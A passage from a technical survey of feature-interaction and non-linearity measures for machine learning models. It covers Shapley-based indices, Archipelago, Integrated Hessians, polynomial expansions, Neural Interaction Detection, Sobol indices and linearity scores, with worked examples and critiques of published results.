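The first row holds the Shapley values and the last row holds the Möbius coefficients, so the method connects the two. As the order increases, the score of a pair changes from 1/3 to −1/6 to 0, although the model stays the same. We can therefore infer little about a pair from its score at order 2 or 3 unless we know that the model contains no larger interactions.

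n-Shapley values recover efficiency at the expense of the recursive axiom. They also break the interaction distribution axiom, which would give single features a score of zero in this model.

Dhamdhere and colleagues had already contrasted the order-2 version with their own index. In their model from the previous section, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c · x₁ · x₂ · x₃, each pair has a Shapley interaction score of c/2. Both the preprint and the published version of their paper give the order-2 version's main effects as 1 − c/3, but the correct value is 1 − c/6. Each feature's Shapley value is 1 + c/3, and subtracting half the sum of its two pair scores, which is c/2, leaves 1 − c/6. Efficiency requires this value, because the three main effects and three pair scores must add up to the true output, 3 + c. The main effects therefore turn negative when c is above 6, not above 3 as they wrote. Their criticism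 still holds, because a feature that adds 1 on its own and never lowers the output should hardly have a negative main effect.

### Faith-Shap as a least-squares fit

Tsai and colleagues designed Faith-Shap so that adding up the scores inside any set of features predicts the output for that set as accurately as possible. It minimises

sum over all S of μ(S) · [ v(S) − (sum of the scores of all groups inside S with up to k features) ]²,

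where a set of s features has the weight

μ(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ].

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must be exact for both, which makes the index efficient.

The product of four features is small enough to solve by hand. By symmetry, every single feature has the same score a and every pair has the same score b. The prediction for a set of s features is then s·a + b·s(s − 1)/2. An exact fit for the full input requires 4a + 6b = 1. Multiplying μ by the number of sets of each size gives total weights of 1, 3/4 and 1 for sets of one, two and three features. The true output for all these sets is 0, so the quantity to minimise is

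a² + ¾(2a + b)² + (3a + 3b)².

Substituting b = (1 − 4a)/6 turns this into a² + ¾(4a/3 + 1/6)² + (a + 1/2)². Its derivative is 20a/3 + 4/3, which is zero at a = −1/5, so b = 3/10.

The predictions of the three efficient indices can now be compared with the true output:

| Features present | True output | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | n-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
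| 2 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted squared error | | 0.271 | 0.138 | 0.146 |

Faith-Shap has the smallest error by construction. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single features but less accurate for sets of three. n-Shapley values come very close to the optimum in this case, although they were not designed to minimize the error.

Faith-Shap also does well on the task example that subtracts 0.2 units for each pair, where Shapley-Taylor gave only zeros. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 built into the example.

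Tsai and colleagues proved that Faith-Shap is the only index of this least-squares type that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. They present it as an advantage that Faith-Shap needs neither the recursive axiom nor the interaction distribution axiom, but it singles out one index by requiring instead that scores come from a weighted fit. That requirement is useful for predicting outputs but irrelevant to finding out what a feature does. For example, the main effect of −1/5 in the product model is a coefficient of the fitted formula, even though no feature in that model lowers the output in any context.

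The same approach with equal weights on all sets gives the index Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Banzhaf. Its pair scores at order 2 are the Banzhaf scores. It is no longer efficient, so it predicts 0.69 instead of 1 for the full input of the product.

### When the indices agree

Bordt and von Luxburg proved that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all give the same scores, the Möbius coefficients, if the model has no interactions larger than the order of explanation. The proof holds for a marginal value function, or for a conditional one if the features are independent. So if two of these indices disagree at order 2, that is evidence that the model has interactions among three or more features. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, because some indices coincide for other reasons. For example, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values are always identical at order 2 when there are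 only three features.

Larger interactions seem to be common in trained models. Bordt and von Luxburg computed all the Möbius coefficients for four kinds of classifier on small tabular datasets and averaged the group sizes, weighting each group by the magnitude of its coefficient. The additive models had no interactions by design. The averages for the others varied widely, and the average was very high for the k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples. This classifier was usually less accurate than the additive model, so its large interactions did not reflect better use of the data. None of the classifiers was a deep network, but the results give no reason to expect an order-2 explanation to be exact.

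### Archipelago's objection

All the indices so far measure how far a group of features departs from additivity. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, in *How does this interaction affect me?*, accept this as a way to detect interactions but not as a measure of what the interacting features contribute. For "not good", the interaction is −1.0, but the phrase lowers the output by only 0.5.

The two numbers can have opposite signs. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a sentiment score by 0.8, and together they lower it by 0.9 because the score can hardly go lower. Their interaction is −0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 = +0.7. The paper reports this pattern in a network's scores for "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", where Shapley-Taylor gave positive scores to pairs of negative words. A user who sees "bad, awful" marked as positive may wrongly conclude that the model is broken.

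Their method, Archipelago, therefore has two separate parts. The first, ArchDetect, looks for interacting pairs. It computes a pair's discrete derivative twice, once with all other features absent and once with all of them present, and averages the squares. It then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups until no feature belongs to more than one. The second part, ArchAttribute, gives each group I the score

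v(I) − v(∅),

which is the change in output when the group appears alone.

In the product of four features, every pair has a detection score of (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. The pairs overlap, so they merge into one group of four with a contribution of 1. This describes the model better than any of the order-2 scores in the first table. Squaring also prevents the cancellation in the three-feature majority vote, where each pair now scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1. But squaring loses the sign, and the two contexts can miss an interaction that exists only when some of the other features are present and others are absent. Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixed cases are unlikely. They found that the strongest pairs in a text model and an image model changed little when they added more random contexts, which supports the assumption for those two models.

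ArchAttribute does not satisfy the part of the dummy axiom that concerns groups. If one feature is useful and another does nothing, the pair gets the useful feature's full contribution, although the two do not interact. ArchAttribute is also efficient only if the groups do not interact with one another. In a deep network, nearly all features may interact at least weakly, and merging every interacting pair would then leave one group containing the whole input. Tsang and colleagues therefore keep only the strongest few pairs, so efficiency is no longer guaranteed. In the product of four features, for example, keeping only the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} would give both groups a score of 0 and leave the output of 1 unaccounted for.

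They trained BERT, a language model, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, then compared ArchAttribute's scores for phrases with labels from human readers. Among the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores, the correlation with these labels was 0.836 for ArchAttribute, 0.286 for Shapley-Taylor and −0.018 for the Shapley interaction index.

This comparison is lopsided because the readers judged the sentiment of a whole phrase, which ArchAttribute measures and an interaction score is designed to exclude. Integrated Gradients, which scores single features but not interactions, reached 0.737 on the same test. The results show that people should not read an interaction score as the sentiment of a phrase, but not that the score measures interaction badly.

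In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) similarly defended their own efficient index. They proved that if a group of features does not interact with the features outside it, its ArchAttribute score equals its Shapley value when we treat the group as one player. This holds because such a group adds the same amount in every context, so any average over contexts gives that amount. In their view, ArchAttribute measures a group's total contribution rather than an interaction, and either quantity may be of interest, depending on the application.

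They also defend the positive scores for pairs of negative words. Their own network's confidence that a review was negative was 0.9981 for "a bad movie" and 0.9984 for "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". The three extra adjectives made almost no difference, so each negative word must contribute less alongside the others than alone, which is what a positive interaction between negative words means. Tsai and colleagues report what looks like the same effect in Faith-Shap, with a score of +0.357 for the two words of "appalling waste" in a negative review.

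The defenders can also point to efficiency. Janizek and colleagues argue that without it nobody would know how to interpret the scale of the scores. It also lets a reader recover the total for "not good" by adding the main effects and the interaction. A reader can't recover those parts from the total, because an additive model could also produce −0.5. With longer inputs, the sum within a phrase only approximates the phrase's total, but an explanation that shows the main effects, the interaction and their sum would still answer most of Archipelago's objection.

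### Choosing an index

Janizek and colleagues call the choice between efficiency and the recursive axiom subjective. A user cannot make that choice from the axioms alone, but can usually make it by considering what the explanation is for.

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| What does this group add to a blank input, beyond what its smaller subgroups add? | Möbius coefficient |
| How does the whole output divide among groups, if main effects must be free of interaction? | Shapley-Taylor |
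| How much does one feature's presence change another's Shapley value? | Shapley interaction |
| How do two features interact when a random half of the input is missing? | Banzhaf |
| How much of a feature's Shapley value comes from its pairs? | n-Shapley (n = 2) |
| Which short formula best predicts the output when features are missing? | Faith-Shap |
| Which features act together, and what does each group contribute in total? | Archipelago |

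## How are interactions measured from derivatives, weights and output variance?

The indices in the last section need only the model's outputs with various features present or absent. Researchers have also measured interactions from a network's derivatives, its weights, and the variance of its output over a dataset. These methods don't have to run the model on every set of features, but each can miss interactions or report false ones.

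### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Gradients is an attribution method for differentiable models. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline b to the actual input x and averages the slope of the output in feature i along the way. It then multiplies this average by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · integral from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + t(x − b) dt.

These scores add up to the output minus the baseline output. Janizek and colleagues noticed that a feature's score is itself a differentiable function of the input, so Integrated Gradients can explain the score too. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients twice. The entry Γᵢⱼ is the part of feature i's score that the second application credits to feature j. For two different features,

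Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) · integral over s and t from 0 to 1 of st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ at the point b + st(x − b) ds dt.

The entries Γᵢⱼ and Γⱼᵢ are equal, and the interaction between features i and j is their sum. The diagonal entry Γᵢᵢ has an extra term that contains the first derivative. Janizek and colleagues interpret this entry as the main effect of feature i. All the entries add up to the output minus the baseline output.

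The double integral is a weighted average of second derivatives along the straight path from baseline to input. The second derivative at a fraction p of the way along it has the weight −p · ln p, which is zero at both ends and largest at about 37% of the way. The discrete derivative, by contrast, depends on the mixed derivative over the whole rectangle between baseline and input.

For f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the first application gives each feature the score x₁x₂/2. The second application splits each score equally between the two features, so all four entries are 1/4. The pair gets 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and the two main effects get 1/4 each. Half of a pure interaction therefore appears as main effects, although neither feature has any effect alone.

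Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derived a general rule that confirms this. If f is a product of features xᵢ raised to powers mᵢ that sum to M, each pair gets the share 2mᵢmⱼ/M² and each single feature gets mᵢ²/M². For x₁ · x₂, the pair gets 1/2 and each feature gets 1/4, as with the Shapley values of Shapley values. For a product of three features, each pair gets 2/9 and each feature gets 1/9.

Unequal powers make the problem worse. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the function x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ to compare attribution methods. Shapley values split its output equally, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to x₁, which they consider fairer. Under their rule for Integrated Hessians, however, about 98% of the output is the main effect of x₁ and only 2% is the interaction, even though the output is zero whenever either feature is at its baseline.

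This is a fault only if one reads Γ₁₁ as a true main effect. Γ₁₁ correctly shows how much the score of x₁ depends on the value of x₁. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose an augmented version that removes the discrepancy. It sets main effects and pairwise interactions equal to their Möbius coefficients, and uses Integrated Hessians only to divide up terms that involve three or more features. For the product x₁ · x₂, the pair then scores 1 and each feature scores 0.

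Integrating along a path can detect interactions that the Hessian at the input misses. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on the exclusive-or function, which is 1 if exactly one of two features is on and 0 otherwise. Integrated Gradients gave the same scores to the input with both features on as to the input with both off. Integrated Hessians distinguished the two, with a negative interaction when both were on. The Hessian was zero at these inputs because the network's output was flat around each of them. However, the path has to pass through the curved region, and the result depends on the path chosen. Sarpong and Commey list several alternatives to the straight line, including paths that adapt to the model.

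### The ReLU problem

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. For example, if the inputs to ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) are 0 or 1, the output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, which gives a discrete interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. But the Hessian is zero everywhere except on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where it does not exist, so a program that checks it at a finite number of points will almost certainly miss the interaction.

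If we apply Integrated Hessians to this function anyway, the off-diagonal entries are zero and the extra first-derivative terms give each feature a main effect of about 0.15. The entries add up to 0.31 instead of 1. A shortfall like this suggests that the method has missed some curvature.

Janizek and colleagues solve the problem by replacing each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth function called softplus,

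softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz)),

which approaches ReLU as β grows. The network needs no retraining. They rely on a proof by other researchers that the replacement barely changes a network's outputs or its first-order attributions. That proof does not cover interactions, which can change a good deal. For softplus(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the values are:

| β | Discrete interaction | Mixed derivative on the crease | Mixed derivative at (1, 1) |
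|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 2.5 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 25 | almost 0 |
| ReLU | 1 | does not exist | 0 |

The total change in output from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is exactly 1 in every row. A small β spreads the crease so widely that the function becomes nearly additive between these points. A large β preserves the interaction but concentrates it in a narrow band. For a network with one softplus unit, Janizek and colleagues proved that the number of points needed along the path is at most proportional to dβ²/ε, where d is the number of features and ε is the permitted error. Increasing β from 10 to 100 raises this limit a hundredfold.

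Softplus does not fix the allocation problem either. As β grows, the entries for this function add up to 1, but the pair gets only 0.35, and each feature gets a main effect of about 0.33 when it should get zero.

### Taylor expansions of the network

The Shapley-Taylor index expands the expected output as a function of the dials. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) instead expands the network itself as a Taylor series in its inputs, around the baseline. Each term is a constant times powers of the differences xᵢ − bᵢ. A term with only one feature, such as (x₁ − b₁)², is an independent effect, and a term with several, such as (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)², is an interaction effect. The paper proves that all the terms containing exactly the features in a group S add up to the Möbius coefficient of S.

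The Möbius coefficient of a pair takes only four runs of the model and no derivatives, so nobody would compute it from a Taylor series. Deng and colleagues use the series to compare attribution methods, by working out how each method shares the effects among single features. Their example is a model that recognises study rooms, with the output

3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book,

where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if not. With all three objects present the output is 5. Occlusion scores a feature by the drop in output when that feature alone is removed.

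| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |
| Occlusion | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Occlusion counts an interaction among three objects three times, once for each object. Deng and colleagues consider an attribution faithful if it assigns each feature's independent effect entirely to that feature and distributes each interaction effect exactly once, only among the features involved. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet these conditions. Occluding whole patches of an image does not, because it can credit a pixel with interactions that do not involve it. The conditions do not specify how to divide an interaction effect among the features involved, so they do not determine whether x₁ should receive half of x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ or nearly all of it.

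One of the fourteen results from Deng and colleagues is misleading. They conclude that Gradient×Input, which multiplies each feature by the slope of the output at the input, uses only a first-order independent effect and ignores interactions. This conclusion treats the network as the linear model that the method implicitly assumes. In the study-room model, however, the slope for the book is 3 + 2 = 5 when the desk and lamp are present. Gradient×Input therefore gives 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and lamp, as occlusion does, and counts the interaction three times.

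The Taylor account also requires the series to add up to the network's output, which it often does not. With a baseline of zero, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is flat near the baseline, so every term of its series is zero, although the output at (1, 1) is 1. Deng and colleagues suggest studying a softplus network to understand a ReLU network. But a Taylor series of softplus converges only within a certain distance of the baseline, which shrinks as β grows. The series converges at (1, 1) only if β is below about 1.8. At that value the discrete interaction is 0.40, compared with 1 for the ReLU, so any softplus whose series converges here is a poor substitute for the ReLU.

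### Turning a network into a polynomial

Other researchers use Taylor series to replace a network with an explicit polynomial whose coefficients people can read like those of a regression. Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *NN2Poly*, convert a trained, fully connected network one layer at a time:

1. The input to each unit in the first hidden layer is a weighted sum of the features, which is a polynomial of order 1.
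2. A Taylor expansion of the activation function around zero, cut off at order q, turns this into a polynomial of order q.
3. Each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of these polynomials, which is again a polynomial, and the expansion repeats.

The coefficient of x₂ · x₃ in the final polynomial then measures how these two features act together over the whole range of inputs.

The expansion orders multiply from layer to layer, so four hidden layers with third-order expansions give a polynomial of order 3⁴ = 81. For a model with ten features, that polynomial would have more than six trillion terms. Morala and colleagues therefore discard every term above a chosen order, such as 2 or 3. They argue that the coefficients of the discarded terms are usually close to zero, but this depends on what the network has learned.

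The expansion also fails if the inputs to the units are too far from zero. For example, the hyperbolic tangent has outputs between −1 and 1, and its third-order expansion is z − z³/3. At z = 1 the expansion gives 0.67, while the true value is 0.76. At z = 3 it gives −6, while the true value is nearly 1. Adding more terms does not help at z = 3, because the series converges only when z is within about 1.57 of zero.

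Morala and colleagues avoid this by scaling the features to lie between −1 and 1 and constraining the weights during training so that the absolute values of the weights into each hidden unit add up to 1. The input to every unit then stays between −1 and 1. They acknowledge that the constraint can make training slower and less effective. Because the method relies on this constraint, it is least reliable for networks already trained without it.

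The NN2Poly paper tested the method on data from the formula 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise, using networks with three hidden layers of 100 units each. Over ten networks, the two largest average coefficients were those of x₂x₃ and x₁, the two terms in the formula. This is an easy test, since the true function was already a polynomial of order 2.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *HOPE*, instead construct a polynomial around one reference input, so their result describes the network only near that input. They calculate the derivatives in a single backward pass through the network. For a network with one input, they show that the error of an expansion of order n is at most

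(range of the nth derivative over the interval) / n! · |distance from the reference input|ⁿ.

The factorial makes the error shrink as n grows, unless the derivatives grow faster. In their analysis, the kth derivative scales with the kth power of the weights, so the expansion tends to converge for small weights and diverge for large ones. They recommend constraining the weights during training, as Morala and colleagues do.

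HOPE has two limitations as a measure of interaction. With ReLUs, it sets every derivative above first order to zero, which leaves a linear polynomial with no interactions. For images, Xiao and colleagues normally calculate only repeated derivatives with respect to the same pixel, which contain no information about interactions between pixels.

The third limitation is that the chain rule Xiao and colleagues print for second and higher derivatives omits the mixed derivatives between hidden units. This causes no error in a network with one hidden layer, because the output is a plain sum over the units, but it can in deeper networks. Suppose the first layer passes x₁ to one unit and x₂ to another, and a later unit applies the hyperbolic tangent to their sum. The true mixed derivative is generally not zero, but their rule gives zero because no first-layer unit receives both features. The rule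 can therefore miss the interactions that arise in later layers.

### Neural Interaction Detection

A network's weights also contain information about interactions, which can be read without derivatives. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights*, start from the observation that two features can interact only if both influence a common hidden unit. If their paths through the network met only in the final sum, the output would be additive in the two features.

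Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, looks only at the first hidden layer. For a group I, the score is

sum over first-layer units u of z_u · (smallest absolute weight from any feature in I to unit u).

The factor z_u measures how strongly unit u can influence the output. Tsang and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adding up the products. With ReLUs, this is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit's activity. They use the smallest absolute weight between the group's features and the unit because a unit that gives almost no weight to one of the features cannot produce much interaction among them.

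The score for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 · min(1, 1) = 1, so the method detects the interaction that the Hessian misses. But it ignores biases and the signs of the weights, so it can report interactions that do not exist. For example, the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) always outputs x₁ + x₂, which is additive. Each of its units contributes 1, for a total score of 2, twice the score of the real interaction in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

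Tsang and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by penalising large weights during training and, in one version, MLP-M, by adding a small separate network for each feature. These small networks can learn the main effects, so the main network is less likely to represent them. To find larger groups without testing every possible group, the method takes the two strongest features at each unit, then the three strongest, and so on, and adds up each group's scores across the units where it appears. Tsang and colleagues then added the top-ranked groups one by one to a simpler model until its accuracy stopped improving.

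The test of pair detection used ten synthetic functions of ten features each, with 30,000 data points per function. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Average AUC over ten functions | AUC on the function F6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Interaction Detection, plain network | 0.92 | 0.98 |
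| Neural Interaction Detection, MLP-M | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Additive Groves (regression trees) | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| RuleFit | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Two-way analysis of variance | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Hierarchical lasso | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The plain network's advantage over Additive Groves depends partly on one function, F6. Without F6, the averages are 0.92 for the plain network, 0.94 for MLP-M and 0.90 for Additive Groves. Tsang and colleagues chose the smallest weight over five other kinds of average because it worked best on these same ten functions, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

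The test compares the scores with the function that generated the data, but the method measures the interactions in a network trained on those data. In F6, for example, the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²) is an interaction, but a sum of three separate parabolas approximates it well, and MLP-M learned roughly that sum. The method gave pairs of these variables low scores, which the test counted as a mistake, but the scores may have described the network accurately.

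On real data, the method found a strong interaction between longitude and latitude in a network that predicts Californian house prices, which makes sense because a location depends on both. But the method does not show whether an interaction is positive or negative. Janizek and colleagues also point out that it does not apply to networks with convolutions, recurrent units or self-attention, which excludes most current language models.

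### Sobol indices and the H-statistic

A different approach asks how much of the variation in a model's output comes from interactions. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, answer this by splitting the model into an average, a function of each feature, a function of each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + sum of fᵢ(xᵢ) + sum of fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Here f₀ is the average output. The function fᵢ(xᵢ) is the average output when feature i has the value xᵢ, minus f₀. The function fᵢⱼ is what remains of the average output for a given pair of values after subtracting f₀, fᵢ and fⱼ. If the features are statistically independent, the variances of all these parts add up to the variance of the output. The Sobol index of a pair is its share,

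Sᵢⱼ = Var(fᵢⱼ) / Var(f).

Now take x₁ · x₂ with independent inputs, each distributed uniformly over a range of length 1:

| Source of variance | Inputs between 0 and 1 | Inputs between −1/2 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 3/144 | 0 |
| x₂ alone | 3/144 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1/144 | 1/144 |
| Total | 7/144 | 1/144 |
| Interaction's share | 1/7 | 1 |

For inputs between 0 and 1, the average output at a given x₁ is x₁/2, so x₁ has a main effect. For inputs centred on zero, positive and negative values of x₂ cancel out, and the average output is zero whatever x₁ is. The model and the variance of its interaction are the same in both cases, but the main effects disappear in the second, which raises the interaction's share from 14% to 100%. A Sobol index therefore depends on the input distribution as well as the model. Two groups could report different shares for the same network simply because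 they tested it on different populations.

The H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in 2008 as part of RuleFit, uses partial dependence functions. The partial dependence PDⱼ(xⱼ) is the average output when feature j has the value xⱼ and the other features take values from the dataset, as in a marginal value function. PDⱼₖ does the same for a pair. After shifting these functions so that each has a mean of zero, the statistic for a pair is

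H² = sum over the data of [PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ]² / sum over the data of PDⱼₖ².

For x₁ · x₂, H² equals the Sobol index, which is 1/7 for the first distribution and 1 for the second. The two measures differ once the model has other features. If we add 10 · x₃ and let all inputs vary between 0 and 1, the Sobol index of x₁ and x₂ falls below 0.1%, because x₃ now accounts for nearly all the variance. H² is still 1/7, because its denominator contains only the joint effect of x₁ and x₂. H² can therefore be high for a pair that hardly affects the output.

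Correlated features are a problem for both measures. Partial dependence combines feature values that rarely or never occur together, such as the floor area of a mansion and a single room. Sobol indices avoid such combinations if the averages are conditional on the known features, but the variances then no longer sum to the output variance. In the earlier example of the additive model x₁ + x₂, with inputs of variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the output has a variance of 3. The average output at a given x₁ is 1.5 · x₁, which has a variance of 2.25, or 75% of the total. The same is true of x₂, so subtracting both shares from 100% leaves −50% for the interaction, which is impossible for a share of variance.

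### One prediction or a whole dataset

Integrated Hessians explain one prediction, and HOPE describes the network near one input. Neural Interaction Detection and NN2Poly describe a trained network as a whole. The H-statistic and Sobol indices summarise the network's behaviour over a dataset. Two features can interact strongly in the prediction for one person's loan application and almost not at all over the dataset, or the reverse.

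The two kinds of measure are closely related in the example of x₁ · x₂. With independent inputs and a marginal value function, the interaction for a single prediction is

(x₁ − mean of x₁) · (x₂ − mean of x₂).

For inputs between 0 and 1, this is 1/4 at the input (1, 1) and −1/4 at (1, 0). The values average to zero over the whole dataset. The average of their squares is 1/144, which is the variance of the interaction in the table above. Summaries of individual interaction scores should therefore use the average of their squares or absolute values, or at least report one of these next to the signed average.

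Another common summary is the expected Hessian, which averages the second derivatives over a dataset. The mixed derivative of x₁ · x₂ is 1 everywhere, so its average is 1 for both input distributions. But the mixed derivative of x₁² · x₂ is 2x₁, which averages to zero if x₁ is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2. If x₂ has the same distribution, the interaction accounts for 4/9 of the output's variance, as measured by the Sobol index. Averaging squared derivatives prevents this cancellation but still gives zero for every ReLU network.

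Scores for individual samples can also show patterns that a single summary would hide. Janizek and colleagues trained a network to predict how patients' leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, using 12,362 measurements and 1,235 features. Integrated Gradients ranked the presence of the drug venetoclax as the most important feature, but its score varied widely between samples. Integrated Hessians attributed some of this variation to a negative interaction with a second drug, artemisinin, and separate experimental data supported the finding. The interaction also varied, and tended to be more negative in patients with higher activity in a particular group of cancer genes.

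## How can the non-linearity of a model's response be measured?

Non-linearity measures compare a response with a straight line, so they can detect a curve in a single feature. Interaction indices count such a curve entirely as a main effect, because it involves no interaction. For example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, x and x² both have a main effect of 1, although halving the input halves x and reduces x² by three quarters.

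### A linear fit to x²

Suppose x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The line closest to x² is then x − 1/6. Its squared error averages 1/180, while the variance of x² is 4/45. The share of the variance that the line reproduces, called R², is

1 − (1/180) / (4/45) = 0.9375.

R² measures errors in the output, so a line can have a high R² even when its slope is wrong. By this standard, x² is nearly linear between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope rises from 0 to 2 while the fitted line has a slope of 1 throughout. The line therefore implies that a small increase in x matters at x = 0, where it has almost no effect, and implies only half the actual effect at x = 1.

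The function x + 0.01 · sin(200x) is a more extreme case. Its ripple is so shallow that a straight line fits the function with an R² of 0.999 on the interval from 0 to 1. But the function's slope varies between −1 and 3 and is negative over about a third of the interval, so the line gives the wrong direction for the effect there.

### The linearity score

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, applies the same calculation to whole networks. If g is the linear function that best imitates the network f over a dataset, the linearity score is

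λ(f) = 1 − (average of [f(x) − g(x)]²) / Var(f(x)).

Eshbaugh trained small ReLU networks on four regression problems and compared each network with its linear imitation and with an ordinary linear regression on the same data. The first three numeric columns give the R² for predicting the true target.

| Dataset | Linear regression | Network | Linear imitation | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x · sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
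| Medical insurance costs | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Concrete strength | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Californian house prices | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The linear imitation of the insurance network reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's output, but predicts costs no better than plain regression. Eshbaugh infers that the network's advantage comes from the non-linear remainder. Any linear imitation would lose this advantage, however high λ is, because apart from sampling noise no linear model can predict a target better than the best linear regression on that target.

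λ also does not measure the network's accuracy, because the formula does not include the true target. A network that had learned 5 − 3x would have a λ of 1 whatever its target. In the table, the most accurate network has the lowest λ.

That network's score also shows what a zero means. Eshbaugh used inputs between −4 and 4, where x · sin(x) is symmetric around zero, so the best line is flat. A λ of zero means that the output has no overall linear trend, and a simple curve can have that property. (The score is slightly negative because an imitation can do worse than a constant on data it was not fitted to.)

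### The superposition test

A single score for a dataset can hide differences between inputs. Alibi, a software library for explaining models, includes a test for the neighbourhood of one input. As Seldon's *LinearityMeasure* documentation describes it, the test compares a weighted average of the outputs at several points with the output at the weighted average of those points:

L = | sum of αᵢ · M(vᵢ) − M(sum of αᵢ · vᵢ) |.

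Here M is the model, the vᵢ are the points and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. L is zero for a linear model. For M(x) = x² at the points 0 and 1 with equal weights, the average output is 0.5 and the output at the midpoint is 0.25, so L is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

The library has two versions of the test. The pairwise version compares the input with each nearby point in turn and averages the results. The global version combines all the nearby points at once, so it can miss interactions. Over a square region, the average of x₁ · x₂ equals the product of the averages of x₁ and x₂, so the global score approaches zero as the number of points grows. The pairwise version detects this interaction, because two equally weighted points that differ by h₁ in one feature and h₂ in the other give a score of |h₁ · h₂|/4.

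The score depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. For x², two points a distance h apart give a score of h²/4, so points 0.1 apart give only 0.0025. Scores are comparable only when the neighbourhoods are similar in size and the outputs are in the same units. Users can take the nearby points from a grid or from the training data. Using training data avoids unrealistic nearby points, but the average of two real examples may still be unrealistic.

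Classifiers need extra care because their last step, which turns raw scores into probabilities, is itself non-linear. If the raw scores are unavailable, Alibi uses the logarithms of the probabilities, and Seldon warns that the result may differ from the true value. For example, suppose a two-class model has raw scores x and 0, which are both linear. When the test is run at the points −2 and 2, the gap is zero for the raw scores but 0.43 for each class's log-probability.

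### A score for one change in the input

People often ask a model what would happen if a feature changed by a certain amount. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, answer with a forward difference, f(x + h) − f(x), where h is the chosen step. The difference is exact, but it does not show whether half the step would produce half the change. They therefore add a non-linearity measure, which compares the model's path with the secant, the straight line between its start and end:

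NLM = 1 − (integral of [f(x + th) − secant(t)]² dt) / (integral of [f(x + th) − mean]² dt).

Both integrals run from t = 0 to t = 1, and the mean is the model's average output along the path. A score of 1 means the output changes linearly along the path. A negative score means the mean describes the output better than the secant does. For x² with a step from 0 to 1, the integrals are 1/30 and 4/45, so the score is 0.625. The linear fit scores higher, at 0.9375, because the regression line can lie below the secant, which must pass through both endpoints.

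Scholbeck and colleagues tried the method on a model of Boston house prices. An extra room per home raised the predicted median value by about $5,400 on average. In one group of 113 districts, the average increase was about $6,800 and the average score was 0.93. But the scores in that group had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so some of its districts must have had responses far from a straight line.

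The measure describes the response only along the path taken. Suppose x₁ moves and x₂ stays fixed. The product x₁ · x₂ then scores 1, because it is linear in x₁. More generally, a response of the form f(x₁) · x₂ has the same score for every non-zero x₂, since x₂² multiplies both integrals and cancels. Adding x₂ to the response doesn't change the score either. Scholbeck and colleagues write that the second feature affected the scores in both kinds of simulation, but this is impossible under their formula.

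We can now compare the three measures on x² over different intervals of length 1:

| Interval | Slope | Linearity score | Forward-difference measure | Superposition of the endpoints |
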